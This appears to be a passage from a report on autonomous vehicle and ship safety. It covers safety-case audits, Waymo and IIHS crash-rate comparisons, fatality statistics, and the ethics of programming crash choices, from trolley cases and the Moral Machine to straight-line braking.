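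An audit of Aurora, which runs driverless lorries in Texas, went further into the evidence. Aurora hired the engineering firm Edge Case, which spent three months on the audit in 2026. Edge Case reviewed the structure of the whole safety case and tested a sample of claims that it chose itself. It found the case "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained". A safety case could fit that description and still contain a false claim outside the sample. Edge Case nevertheless drew a much stronger conclusion, announcing that the finding emphasised the system's "readiness for America's highways".

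Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board. Aurora disclosed this and, according to Truck News' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora’s autonomous trucking safety case*, said he had no part in choosing the project or influencing the findings. The disclosure helps readers decide how much weight to give the audit, but an auditor with no such connection would have been better.

The Center for Auto Safety's *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) would have regulators ask every applicant whether competent, independent auditors have passed its safety case. Publishing the results would also help. Zoox released a detailed framework for its safety testing in August 2026, but InsideEVs' *Here's How Zoox's Robotaxi Safety Testing Will Work* says it is unclear whether the company will share the test results.

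### Twenty-two encounters at sea

Researchers who test collision avoidance for ships often use a much smaller set of scenarios, the 22 Imazu cases, which date from 1987. Each gives the starting positions and headings of ships that are about to come into conflict. The ship being tested meets one other ship in cases 1 to 4, two in cases 5 to 11, and three in cases 12 to 22. *Provably Safe Finite-Time Guidance for Marine Vehicles* (2024) tested a simulated high-speed hydrofoil in all 22 cases.

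Many researchers use the same cases, so they can compare their methods directly, but they need to look at more than collisions. In *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships*, one of the older methods tested for comparison generally found short paths without colliding, but it crossed unsafely in front of another ship in cases 4, 6 and 13.

The 22 cases are also well known, so a developer can adjust a system until it passes them all. Testers could make this harder by varying the speeds and positions and by having some other ships break the rules. In *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025), collisions occurred when the other vessel did not react as the rules required. In one of the paper's experiments, a simulated container ship complied with the traffic rules 95 per cent of the time and a tanker 85 per cent, so testers can't assume that a result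 for one ship will hold for another.

Real accidents can supply scenarios too. *Active Learning-augmented Intention-aware Obstacle Avoidance of Autonomous Surface Vehicles in High-traffic Waters* (2024) used position records from a 2015 collision off Japan. The give-way ship had not turned, and the crew of the other ship had misread its intentions. In the second ship's place, the software correctly predicted how the give-way ship would pass and avoided it. When the researchers fed it a wrong prediction, it still avoided the collision, though by a slightly smaller distance. This is a useful check, but it covers only one accident, compared with 72 in the Chandler study.

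Sea trials are too slow to fill the gap. Each encounter can take more than ten minutes, and then the ships must return to position. At one encounter every half hour, a ten-hour day allows 20, not quite enough to run every Imazu case once. Trials are probably more useful for checking the simulator, as Waymo does with its 70 track tests. If the real ship turns more slowly than the simulated one, every simulated passing distance may be wrong.

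Classification societies, the private bodies that check ships against technical rules, usually approve new technology in stages. A society may start with an approval in principle, which means its engineers have found no fundamental obstacle in the concept. Later it reviews the detailed design, and its surveyors attend tests and sea trials. An approval in principle comes before these checks, so it is weak evidence about how a finished ship will behave.

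Shipbuilders and owners pay these societies, which raises the same concern about independence as the audits of Waymo and Aurora. ABS, an American society, is a partner in the study of the ore carrier whose bridge would sometimes be empty. If ABS were later asked to approve that bridge, it would need reviewers who had no part in the study.

### Scoring good seamanship

Testers can measure how early a ship turned, how far it turned and how much room it left. Woerner and colleagues measure compliance with the COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, in a similar way. Good seamanship is harder to score, because it sometimes means departing from the rules.

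A score that rewards stand-on ships for holding their course would penalise one that turned in time to avoid a collision after the give-way ship failed to turn. A system that complied 100 per cent of the time might never make an exception, even when it should.

Experienced officers could judge aspects of ship handling that a formula can't measure. Testers could show them the tracks of ships in a range of encounters, some steered by people and some by software, without revealing which was which. This would directly test the claim by the developers of MAXCMAS that their system was indistinguishable from a good seafarer. Some of the encounters would have to be ones in which following the usual rule leads to a collision, because almost any competent system will look like a good sailor when the other ship follows the rules.

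Officers will score the same track differently, and testers should measure by how much. If two officers typically differ by three points out of ten, a one-point gap between the software and a human crew is little evidence of a real difference. The officers should also give their scores before they learn how each encounter ended, or they may rate a poor turn highly because it happened to end well.

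## Are driverless cars safer than human drivers so far?

Waymo's driverless cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. Waymo and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reached nearly the same figure by different methods. The evidence on deaths is much weaker, because fatal crashes are so rare that Waymo's cars have only just driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. Other American operators have not published the mileage needed for a comparison.

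### Waymo's count

Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars had over 271.3 million miles, up to the end of June 2026, with the number it would expect if average human drivers had driven the same miles. For the first three rows below, Waymo publishes the percentages and the number of crashes avoided, and the totals are calculated from those figures.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's cars | Difference |
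|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |

Three serious crashes is a small number, so luck could have affected the count. But a standard 95 per cent confidence interval around three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 would be 85 per cent below the benchmark of 58. Luck therefore can't explain the gap, though an inaccurate benchmark could.

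The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. A cautious car can avoid most intersection crashes, but it has little control over the driver behind it.

### Building a human benchmark

The expected numbers come from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven. Waymo uses records from the counties where its cars operate and includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, excluding freeways. The comparison therefore can't show whether driverless cars are safe on freeways.

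Waymo then adjusts for location. Suppose, using invented numbers, that human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If they do 20 per cent of their driving downtown, their average is 2.8. For a driverless fleet that does 70 per cent of its driving downtown, the fair comparison is 4.8, the rate human drivers would have with the same mix of streets. If the fleet has 2.4 crashes per million miles, its rate is 14 per cent lower than the overall human average but 50 per cent lower than the adjusted human rate.

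The same method can't adjust for the time of day, because the mileage estimates are annual averages. Human crash rates are generally higher late at night, so a taxi fleet that does a lot of night driving would look worse than it should.

Police records also leave out an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes, according to NHTSA. Waymo corrects for this by multiplying the recorded rate by 100/68, or about 1.47, but only in the "any injury" comparison. Without the correction, the expected number of crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's cars would have 74 per cent fewer injury crashes instead of 82. The correction is based on a national estimate, so it may be wrong for a particular city.

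A subtler mistake is to compare one group's crashed vehicles with another group's crashes. Suppose two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles. If a Waymo car covers 100 miles and then hits a human driver's car, Waymo has had one crash in 100 miles, because only its own car's mileage counts. Waymo looks twice as dangerous, although each driver crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo avoids this mistake by counting crashed vehicles for both its own cars and human drivers. The choice makes a large difference. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

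The average human driver is also a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive while attentive. Old cars lower the standard too, and there is better evidence of their effect. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90 per cent fewer than those from the 2018 to 2021 model years, so vehicle age explains little of the difference.

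### The insurance institute's study

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, tried to solve the reporting problem by removing the driverless crashes that a human would not have reported, rather than by raising the human crash figure.

They started with the reports that companies sent to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024, under a federal order that then covered even the slightest contact. After removing duplicates, they had 977 incidents. They dropped those off public roads, those with a human driving, and those that were hardly crashes, such as a parking gate arm hitting a car. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

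The result depends on this filter. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 of the 736 incidents, in about 50 million miles. Counting all 372 would give a rate 83 per cent higher than the human one, but that would compare incidents as minor as scraped bumpers with human crashes serious enough for a police report. Counting only the 25 that the researchers considered clearly reportable would give a rate 88 per cent lower than the human one. Teoh and colleagues also included the "maybe" cases, which makes their comparison less favourable to Waymo.

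| Area | Waymo's driverless crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% more |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |

The Austin figure is almost meaningless, because Waymo's cars had driven only 555,000 miles there and had two crashes. With one crash, their crash rate would have been 48 per cent lower than that of human drivers.

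San Francisco deserves more attention because it had 25 crashes. The human crash rate there is the lowest of the four, which probably explains part of the result. That rate covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars mostly stayed in the city itself. Police there may also record fewer minor crashes, since people were hurt in 53 per cent of recorded human crashes around San Francisco, compared with 44 per cent around Los Angeles. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76 per cent lower than the human rate, though that is based on only five crashes.

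### Why the two results differ

IIHS's 68 per cent covers every crash worth reporting to the police, including those that only damaged a car, while Waymo's 95 per cent covers serious injuries and deaths. Waymo's data also runs 18 months longer and includes more than five times as many miles.

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and Waymo found 82 per cent fewer. Waymo's method gives higher crash rates for both its cars and human drivers, but by about the same factor, so the percentage hardly changes.

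The Waymo and IIHS benchmarks match overall but differ widely in San Francisco. Waymo estimates that human drivers there would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS estimates 1.27. Without its correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's figure falls to about 4.6, still more than three times the IIHS figure. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, removing that correction makes the two benchmarks nearly identical. The difference in San Francisco probably comes mainly from the area each benchmark covers and from Waymo's location adjustment.

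More than half of the injury crashes that Waymo expects from human drivers are in San Francisco, so this benchmark has a big effect on its total. If the IIHS rate, corrected for unreported crashes, were right for San Francisco, Waymo's cars would have about 71 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers across all its cities, a smaller but still large improvement.

Empty cars also improve both results. In the IIHS study, the car was empty in 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes, so fewer people could be hurt. That benefits the public, but it doesn't show better driving. Airbags are a useful check because they deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with a deployed airbag.

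The IIHS study is a preprint and had to rely on Waymo for mileage and crash descriptions. It recommends that regulators require companies to report mileage by month and place, since nobody can keep reading every crash report by hand as fleets grow.

### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it says its cars have not driven far enough. In 2016 RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far would be enough if nobody died, the most favourable assumption.

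1. If a fleet would be expected to have a certain number of deaths over some distance, the chance that it has none is e raised to minus that number.
2. That chance falls to 5 per cent when the expected number is 3.0.
3. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.
4. They would therefore be expected to have 3.0 deaths in 3.0 / 1.09 × 100 million miles, or about 275 million miles.

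Driving 275 million miles without a death would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a driverless fleet is less deadly than the average driver. Waymo's cars have driven almost that far, but people have died in crashes involving them, so the calculation no longer applies.

Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) counts three fatal crashes up to late August 2026:

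- In San Francisco in January 2025, a human driver ran into an empty Waymo car that was standing in traffic. At least five other vehicles were involved, and one person died.
- In Tempe in September 2025, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car. The federal *NHTSA SGO crash report* gives the car's speed as 8 mph and says it was slowing to turn into a parking lot.
- In Dallas in August 2026, an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him into a Waymo car's lane. According to Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, the Waymo car had already slowed from 24 mph to about 5 mph because it had detected him entering the road.

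Only the first two occurred during the 271.3 million miles. The Dallas crash happened after June, and the total does not include miles driven in Dallas.

Two fatal crashes in that distance is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles. The true rate could be higher, since a more dangerous fleet might have had only two by luck. The second column below gives an upper limit on the expected number of fatal crashes over the same distance. If the expected number were any higher, the chance of seeing as few as happened would be under 5 per cent.

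| Fatal crashes so far | Upper bound on the expected number | Upper bound per 100 million miles, over 271.3 million | Miles needed to show a rate below 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.11 | 136 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 1.75 | 215 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 2.32 | 286 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 2.86 | 352 million |
| 4 | 9.15 | 3.37 | 416 million |

The 2.2 in the last column is a human rate per 100 million miles, in the same units as Waymo's. It comes from Teoh and colleagues' data, which include 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on city roads other than freeways. Waymo's observed rate is a third of that, but its upper bound of 2.32 is slightly higher. A fleet as deadly as those human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage about 6 per cent of the time. The evidence leans clearly in Waymo's favour but falls just short of the usual standard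 for statistical significance.

A result this close could change with a slightly different benchmark. The human figure uses data from 2021 to 2024, leaves out Atlanta, and is not adjusted for the streets Waymo's cars use. It also includes all types of vehicles.

RAND's 1.09 is the wrong number to compare with Waymo's record because it counts deaths, while the figure for Waymo's two crashes counts vehicles. A crash between two cars that kills one person adds one death but two vehicles. RAND's number also includes rural roads and freeways. Most of the gap between Waymo's upper bound of 2.32 and RAND's 1.09 comes from these differences in units and roads, so comparing the two would misleadingly suggest that Waymo's cars might be twice as deadly as human drivers.

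The count of three may already be out of date. *Video shows crash with 2 Waymos in Arizona that injured 3* reports that a speeding truck hit two stopped Waymo cars in Phoenix on 16 November 2026 and that one person had life-threatening injuries. If that person died, the count would have to rise by two, because the one fatal crash involved two Waymo vehicles.

### Tesla, Zoox, China and ships

Zoox had 18 crashes in California in 2026 up to early October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). That count can't show whether Zoox is doing well or badly without the number of miles its cars drove. The rate would be six crashes per million miles if they had driven three million miles, but two if they had driven nine million.

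Raw crash counts can mislead even when the mileage is known. The newspaper reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, while its crashes per million miles fell from about 57 in 2023 to under six in 2026. More driving explains much of the rise. The rate may have fallen partly because, since June 2025, companies no longer have to report many of the slightest contacts.

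Even with full mileage data, Tesla's figures would be hard to compare. In early October 2026, its robotaxis in Austin were about to run until 11 p.m. instead of 10, and Elon Musk said the company was still working on detecting pets in the dark. Staying off the road late at night avoids some of the most dangerous hours, so the human benchmark should exclude those hours too. Tesla's cars also lack the lidar that Waymo's and Zoox's have, so Waymo's record is weak evidence of Tesla's safety. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco told the Los Angeles Times that the best systems crash less often than human drivers, but nobody can yet say this of the industry as a whole.

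Chinese companies such as Baidu and Pony.ai run driverless taxis mainly in Chinese cities, where the American reporting order does not apply. To compare them with Waymo, researchers would need the companies' driverless mileage, a common definition of a crash, and the crash rate of human drivers on the same streets.

A similar comparison for ships would need the number of serious collisions and the amount of traffic each ship met, for both autonomous and crewed ships on the same routes. Collecting enough data would take a long time. If crewed ships of some type had one serious collision per 100 years of service (an invented figure), then by RAND's reasoning autonomous ships would need about 300 years of service without one to show that they were safer, which a fleet of ten would take 30 years to accumulate.

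### Is a lower crash rate enough?

Engineers say a system has a positive risk balance when it causes no more harm overall than the human drivers it is compared with. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman accepts this as a minimum but argues that a car can meet it and still be unacceptable.

He imagines that driverless cars replace all human drivers in the United States and that road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000. All 10,000 victims are children on school crosswalks, hit by speeding cars that have run red lights. Far fewer people die, but hardly anyone would accept this outcome. Waymo's figures show no shift of harm towards pedestrians and cyclists, since injury crashes involving them fell at least as much as injury crashes overall. But the figures don't separate children from adults, so a danger concentrated around schools could go unnoticed.

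Software updates are also a problem, because part of a good record comes from versions no longer in use. If a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes, Waymo's cars would have about 13 in the next ten million miles instead of seven, but the overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.70 per million miles. The change would be much clearer in the new release's own record, but even there an increase in serious injuries or deaths would take far longer to detect.

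Koopman also objects when companies dismiss crashes that someone else caused. Waymo's cars were probably not the main cause of 54 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, and Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* reaches a similar conclusion about 45 serious ones. Koopman would ask whether the car could reasonably have avoided the crash. In Denver in August 2026, for example, a driver hit another car and pushed it into the back of a stopped Waymo car. Police blamed that driver for following too closely, and Waymo said its car had stopped for a pedestrian. Two drivers said it had stopped suddenly for no apparent reason. If they were right, a smoother stop might have prevented the crash, whoever was legally at fault. Waymo's main statistics include crashes regardless of fault, so this objection applies more to how companies describe individual crashes.

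His broadest objection is to using one number for many duties. A car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to its crash rate, and neither does one that blocks a fire engine. Koopman would instead set a separate minimum for each duty, so that a good score on one could not make up for failing another. The evidence on Waymo's cars bears on his criteria unevenly:

| Koopman's criterion | Evidence on Waymo's cars |
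|---|---|
| No more harm overall than comparable human-driven vehicles | Strong for injuries, inconclusive for deaths |
| Avoiding crashes as well as a competent professional driver | Crash rates compare them only with average drivers |
| No substantial increase in risk for any one group | Good for pedestrians and cyclists, with no separate figures for children |
| No unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall | NHTSA is still examining the school bus recall |
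| Obeying road rules, except for good reason | Repeated school bus violations |
| Nothing that could cost a human driver their licence | Crash rates don't measure this |
| Meeting the industry's safety and security standards | Outside auditors have checked some of Waymo's processes |
| No added risk across the whole transport system | Depends on which journeys the cars replace |

Waymo miscalculates when it argues that its cars could increase crashes overall only if they increased total driving by more than 80 per cent. If its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, they could drive about 5.6 miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes rose. But if a passenger would otherwise have taken a train, the ride adds some risk even in a very safe car, because it replaces no human driving.

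The main reply to Koopman is that delaying driverless cars also harms people. Waymo cites a RAND study that modelled two policies, allowing driverless cars when they are slightly safer than human drivers or waiting until they are much safer. RAND found that allowing them earlier could prevent more harm. If driverless cars did a tenth of American driving and had 20 per cent fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, they would save about 800 lives a year, so a five-year delay would lead to about 4,000 more deaths.

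This argument depends on the evidence that the cars are already safer. If they had 20 per cent more deaths per mile, the same delay would save 4,000 lives. The injury figures make a higher death rate unlikely for Waymo's cars on the city streets where they already drive, but they don't show that it is unlikely for a company that has published no mileage, or on roads and in weather where Waymo's cars have rarely driven.

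Koopman sees no reason to hold a car back for further improvement once it meets every minimum requirement. He disagrees with the industry about cars that do well on average but fail at something specific. Regulators can often deal with such a failure by limiting when or where the cars drive, as the Austin school district suggested, instead of stopping the whole service.

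## Should a vehicle be programmed to choose who is harmed?

Even a driverless car that crashes far less often than human drivers will sometimes be unable to avoid hitting someone. If it can still steer, its software may determine who gets hurt. A dilemma case is a situation in which every available action harms someone and the choice determines who is harmed. Philosophers and psychologists have written a great deal about these cases, although none of the collisions in Tempe, San Francisco and Santa Monica was one. There is fairly wide agreement that a car should not choose by sex or social status, but people still disagree about whether it should try to save the most lives, protect its passenger or simply brake.

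### The trolley problem

In the best-known trolley case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people on a track. A bystander can pull a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another version, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. People typically respond very differently to the two cases, although one person dies to save five in both.

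In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, Nyholm (2023) uses "the trolley problem" to mean the puzzle of why killing one person to save several is sometimes permissible and sometimes not. The puzzle includes cases without trolleys, such as why a doctor may not kill a healthy patient to give his organs to five others.

The trolley problem is easy to adapt to cars. In one version, a truck leaves its lane and heads straight for a self-driving car with five passengers, who will die unless the car swerves onto the pavement and kills an elderly pedestrian. The manufacturer decides in advance what every car running its software will do, whereas the bystander at the switch makes a single decision about one trolley.

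### A car for other people to buy

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, asked Americans about such cars in six online surveys. These are some of the results:

| Question | Participants | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 182 | 76% said yes |
| Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save one pedestrian? | 451 | 23% approved |
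| How likely are you to buy the car, if you and a relative would be in it? (median, out of 100) | 259 | 50 if it protects its passengers, 19 if it minimises deaths |
| How likely are you to buy a car if the government regulates such sacrifices? (median, out of 100) | 393 | 21 with the regulation, 59 without |

Most participants in research by Bonnefon and colleagues thought that a car should minimise deaths, and they wanted other people to have one that did. But they preferred to have a car that would protect them. The researchers call this a social dilemma, because everyone gains if all cars minimise deaths, but each buyer has a reason to choose one that doesn't.

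Governments often solve such problems by law, such as by requiring vaccination before children start school. But participants mostly opposed a law requiring cars to sacrifice passengers. If such a law discouraged people from buying driverless cars, and those cars were safer overall, it could cause more deaths than it prevented.

These purchases were hypothetical. The researchers paid participants 25 cents each in 2015, when hardly anyone had ridden in a driverless car, and they warn that attitudes may change. Most driverless cars now in service are taxis, whose passengers don't choose the software, so companies competing for riders, rather than individual buyers, may be the ones tempted to favour the passenger.

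### The Moral Machine

The same three researchers then joined a larger team that put dilemmas on a public website, the Moral Machine. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed nearly 40 million decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

Visitors saw 13 dilemmas in a session and clicked on the outcome they preferred in each. In one, a car's brakes fail. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy riding in it.

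The dilemmas varied nine things:

- whether the victims were humans or pets, and how many there were
- their age, sex, fitness and social status
- whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally
- whether the car had to swerve to spare them.

Because several of these changed at once, the researchers used a statistical method called conjoint analysis to estimate how much each one affected a character's chance of being spared.

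The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters had a 49 percentage point higher chance of being spared than old ones. Because one group always died, this means visitors spared the young in about three choices out of four. The preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were weak.

Awad and colleagues also compared the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster covers North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster includes Latin America and France. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, where respondents also strongly favoured women and fit people.

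Some differences between countries correlated with economic and legal conditions, though the correlations don't establish causes. Respondents in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. Respondents in countries with more economic inequality showed a stronger preference for sparing people of high status.

The large number of answers makes random error tiny, but it doesn't make the website's visitors representative of their countries. The website also presented every character's identity and fate as certain, which they could never be for a real car.

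### An option to treat people equally

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not say that a characteristic should make no difference. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested the effect of this restriction with about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain. Among those who had to choose between two groups, 87.7 per cent chose to save women over men. When participants could also choose to treat the two groups equally, 97.9 per cent did so.

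Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that two of the options mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. The third could just as accurately have read "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much worse.

This objection is fair, and Bigman and Gray's second study partly supports it. Its equal option stated that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. The share of participants choosing this option fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, but 92.6 per cent still wanted the car to ignore gender, and 84.7 per cent wanted it to ignore status.

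The reply also included unpublished data from 585,531 Moral Machine users, who had used sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with the middle meaning equal treatment. Most of the slider results matched the earlier ones, including the preference for the young. On social status, however, users had favoured the rich in their forced choices but equality on the sliders. Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier forced choices, which may have influenced where it ended up. The pattern was similar, though, among users who had moved the slider in question.

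Treating people equally also doesn't tell a car what to do. If a woman is in front of it and a man is to one side, software that ignores their sex still has to decide whether to swerve. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) therefore offered 102 people three impartial rules, one at a time, alongside the option of favouring either victim. Participants chose the impartial rule 76 per cent of the time when it was to stay on course, 67 per cent when it was to pick at random and 61 per cent when it was to alternate between victims.

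Although the impartial options explicitly mentioned killing, participants still chose them in 90 per cent of cases about gender and 74 per cent of cases about status, but in only 41 per cent of cases about age. In Bigman and Gray's two studies, the figure for age had been 77 and then 61 per cent. Whether a car should favour children therefore remains contested, and people's answers depend heavily on how researchers ask the question.

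### From what people prefer to what is right

A perfect survey would still show only what people prefer. Bigman and Gray imagine a version of the Moral Machine that forces visitors to choose between black and white pedestrians. The answers might reveal a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that cars should act on it.

In *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, Nyholm (2018) gives further reasons for caution. Most people have little experience of these cars, and surveys record their choices without asking them to justify them. Their answers can also be impossible to apply, because many people want their own car to protect them and everyone else's to minimise deaths, and no rule can give that to everyone. The philosopher John Harris objects more sharply that societies should settle matters of life and death through careful moral and legal deliberation, not gut reactions to cartoons.

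Awad and colleagues say that officials who refuse to give children priority will have to explain why, and should expect a backlash when a car kills a child. They also argue that ethicists' agreement would be useless if the public rejected it and refused to use the cars. They don't claim that the majority should decide. Their arguments are a good reason to study public opinion before announcing a policy, but a weaker reason to adopt whatever the public prefers, especially when a change of wording moves the result by 20 points.

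### Does the comparison help?

In 2016, Nyholm and Jilles Smids made the main case against relying on trolley cases. In a trolley case, the outcome of each action is known, but a car's designers have only probabilities. Trolley cases also set aside who is responsible for the danger, a central question after a real crash. The person at the switch has to decide in seconds, but engineers have months and so can't blame a poor decision on panic.

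In a 2018 paper about everyday driving, Johannes Himmelreich doubts that solutions to trolley cases would help much in new and uncertain situations. Cars pass parked vans on almost every street, and how fast they do so affects how many people get hurt. In *The folly of trolleys* (2018), Roff likewise argues that the attention to trolley cases hides design choices that matter far more.

In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Geoff Keeling defends the thought experiments against objections including that such cases will never happen and that they differ too much from real collisions. Simplified cases, like controlled experiments, can isolate a single factor. If only the number of victims changes, people can work out whether the number matters. An engineer who sets the penalty for hitting two people has to decide whether it should be double the penalty for hitting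 one.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A trolley case can test a moral principle without modelling driving realistically. But it can't show how small a risk must be before a car may impose it on someone, a question that arises on every trip.

### Braking in a straight line

Engineers often say the car should just brake. In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, Davnall (2019) develops this into a full argument. She considers a car with working brakes that will hit something whether it goes straight or swerves, with no other vehicle involved.

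1. Tyres have a limited amount of grip, and braking and turning both use it.
2. A car that swerves therefore can't brake as hard. It either hits something at a higher speed or exceeds the available grip and skids.
3. Speed matters a great deal. In research she cites, a pedestrian's risk of death at 50 kilometres an hour is more than twice the risk at 40, and over five times the risk at 30.
4. A skidding car may spin and hit something sideways, without the protection of its crumple zone. For a driver in a 30 mph impact, the risk of death is 3 per cent from the front and 25 per cent from the side.
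5. Swerving could still be better if the car knew that it would do much less harm to one side. It usually can't know this, because its sensors may miss people at the back of a group, and a child in the road may jump towards the pavement just as the car turns there.

Davnall is right that swerving reduces the braking available, but the reduction can be smaller than this suggests. The braking and steering forces act at right angles, so they combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle, whereas Davnall simply adds them.

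Suppose a car is doing 50 kilometres an hour when its brakes take hold, a pedestrian is 10 metres ahead, and the tyres can provide a total acceleration of 7 metres per second squared for braking and steering combined. If the car brakes in a straight line, it hits her at 26 kilometres an hour. If it uses 3 metres per second squared for steering, it still has √(7² − 3²), or about 6.3, for braking. After 10 metres it is doing 29 kilometres an hour and has moved about 1.2 metres sideways, which is barely enough to miss someone who was in front of the middle of the car.

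But if the steering takes effect a fifth of a second late, the car moves only about three-quarters of a metre sideways and still hits her, faster than if it had only braked. Swerving reduces the braking only slightly, but its success depends on timing and grip that the car can't be sure of. This supports Davnall's view when there is someone else to one side.

Her argument is weaker when the space beside the car is clear. She doubts that a car should swerve even towards an empty verge, because the verge might hide a bump or a ditch. This seems too strict for an empty paved lane that the car has been observing for several seconds. Mobileye's rule, which lets a car cross a solid line to avoid a fallen cyclist, is more sensible in that case.

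Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021) point out in *Autonomous Driving Ethics* that the obstacles may also be at different distances. If the person to the side were 13 metres away instead of 10, the swerving car would hit that person at about 19 kilometres an hour, compared with 26 for the pedestrian straight ahead.

Davnall leaves out brake failure, the Moral Machine's example, because it is rare in modern cars and they can monitor their own brakes. She also accepts that other vehicles complicate the argument for braking. Braking does little to soften a head-on collision with a truck, and braking hard for a loose tarpaulin may cause a truck behind to hit the car. In those situations, she claims only that an emergency stop is worth considering.

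Even where she is right about the physics, braking in a straight line means any harm falls on whoever is in front. There are good reasons for that policy, such as making the car predictable, but they are partly ethical.

### One case, six rules

Suppose three people step into the road in front of a driverless car carrying one passenger, and the car can't stop in time. It can brake in a straight line, steer into a wall, or steer onto the pavement, where one person is standing.

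| Action | Chance of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in a straight line | 30% for each of the three people in the road | 0.90 |
| Steer onto the pavement | 60% for the bystander, 2% for the passenger | 0.62 |
| Steer into the wall | 70% for the passenger | 0.70 |

Writers on the subject have proposed or discussed six ways to program the car, and they lead to different actions.

| Rule | What the car does |
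|---|---|
| Minimise deaths | Steers onto the pavement |
| Protect the passenger | Brakes in a straight line |
| Give the worst-off person the best chance (Rawlsian) | Brakes in a straight line |
| Follow the owner's setting | Any of the three, depending on the setting |
| Choose at random | Any of the three, with equal chances |
| Have no special rule, and brake | Brakes in a straight line |

**Minimising deaths** depends on estimates the car must make in a fraction of a second. If the bystander's risk were 70 per cent instead of 60, the total for the pavement would be 0.72 and the car would steer into the wall. If a second person were hidden behind the bystander and each faced a 60 per cent risk, the pavement would be the worst choice, at 1.22. People can also be worse off under this rule for being careful. If a car that minimised harm had to hit one of two motorcyclists, it would hit the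 one wearing a helmet rather than the one without.

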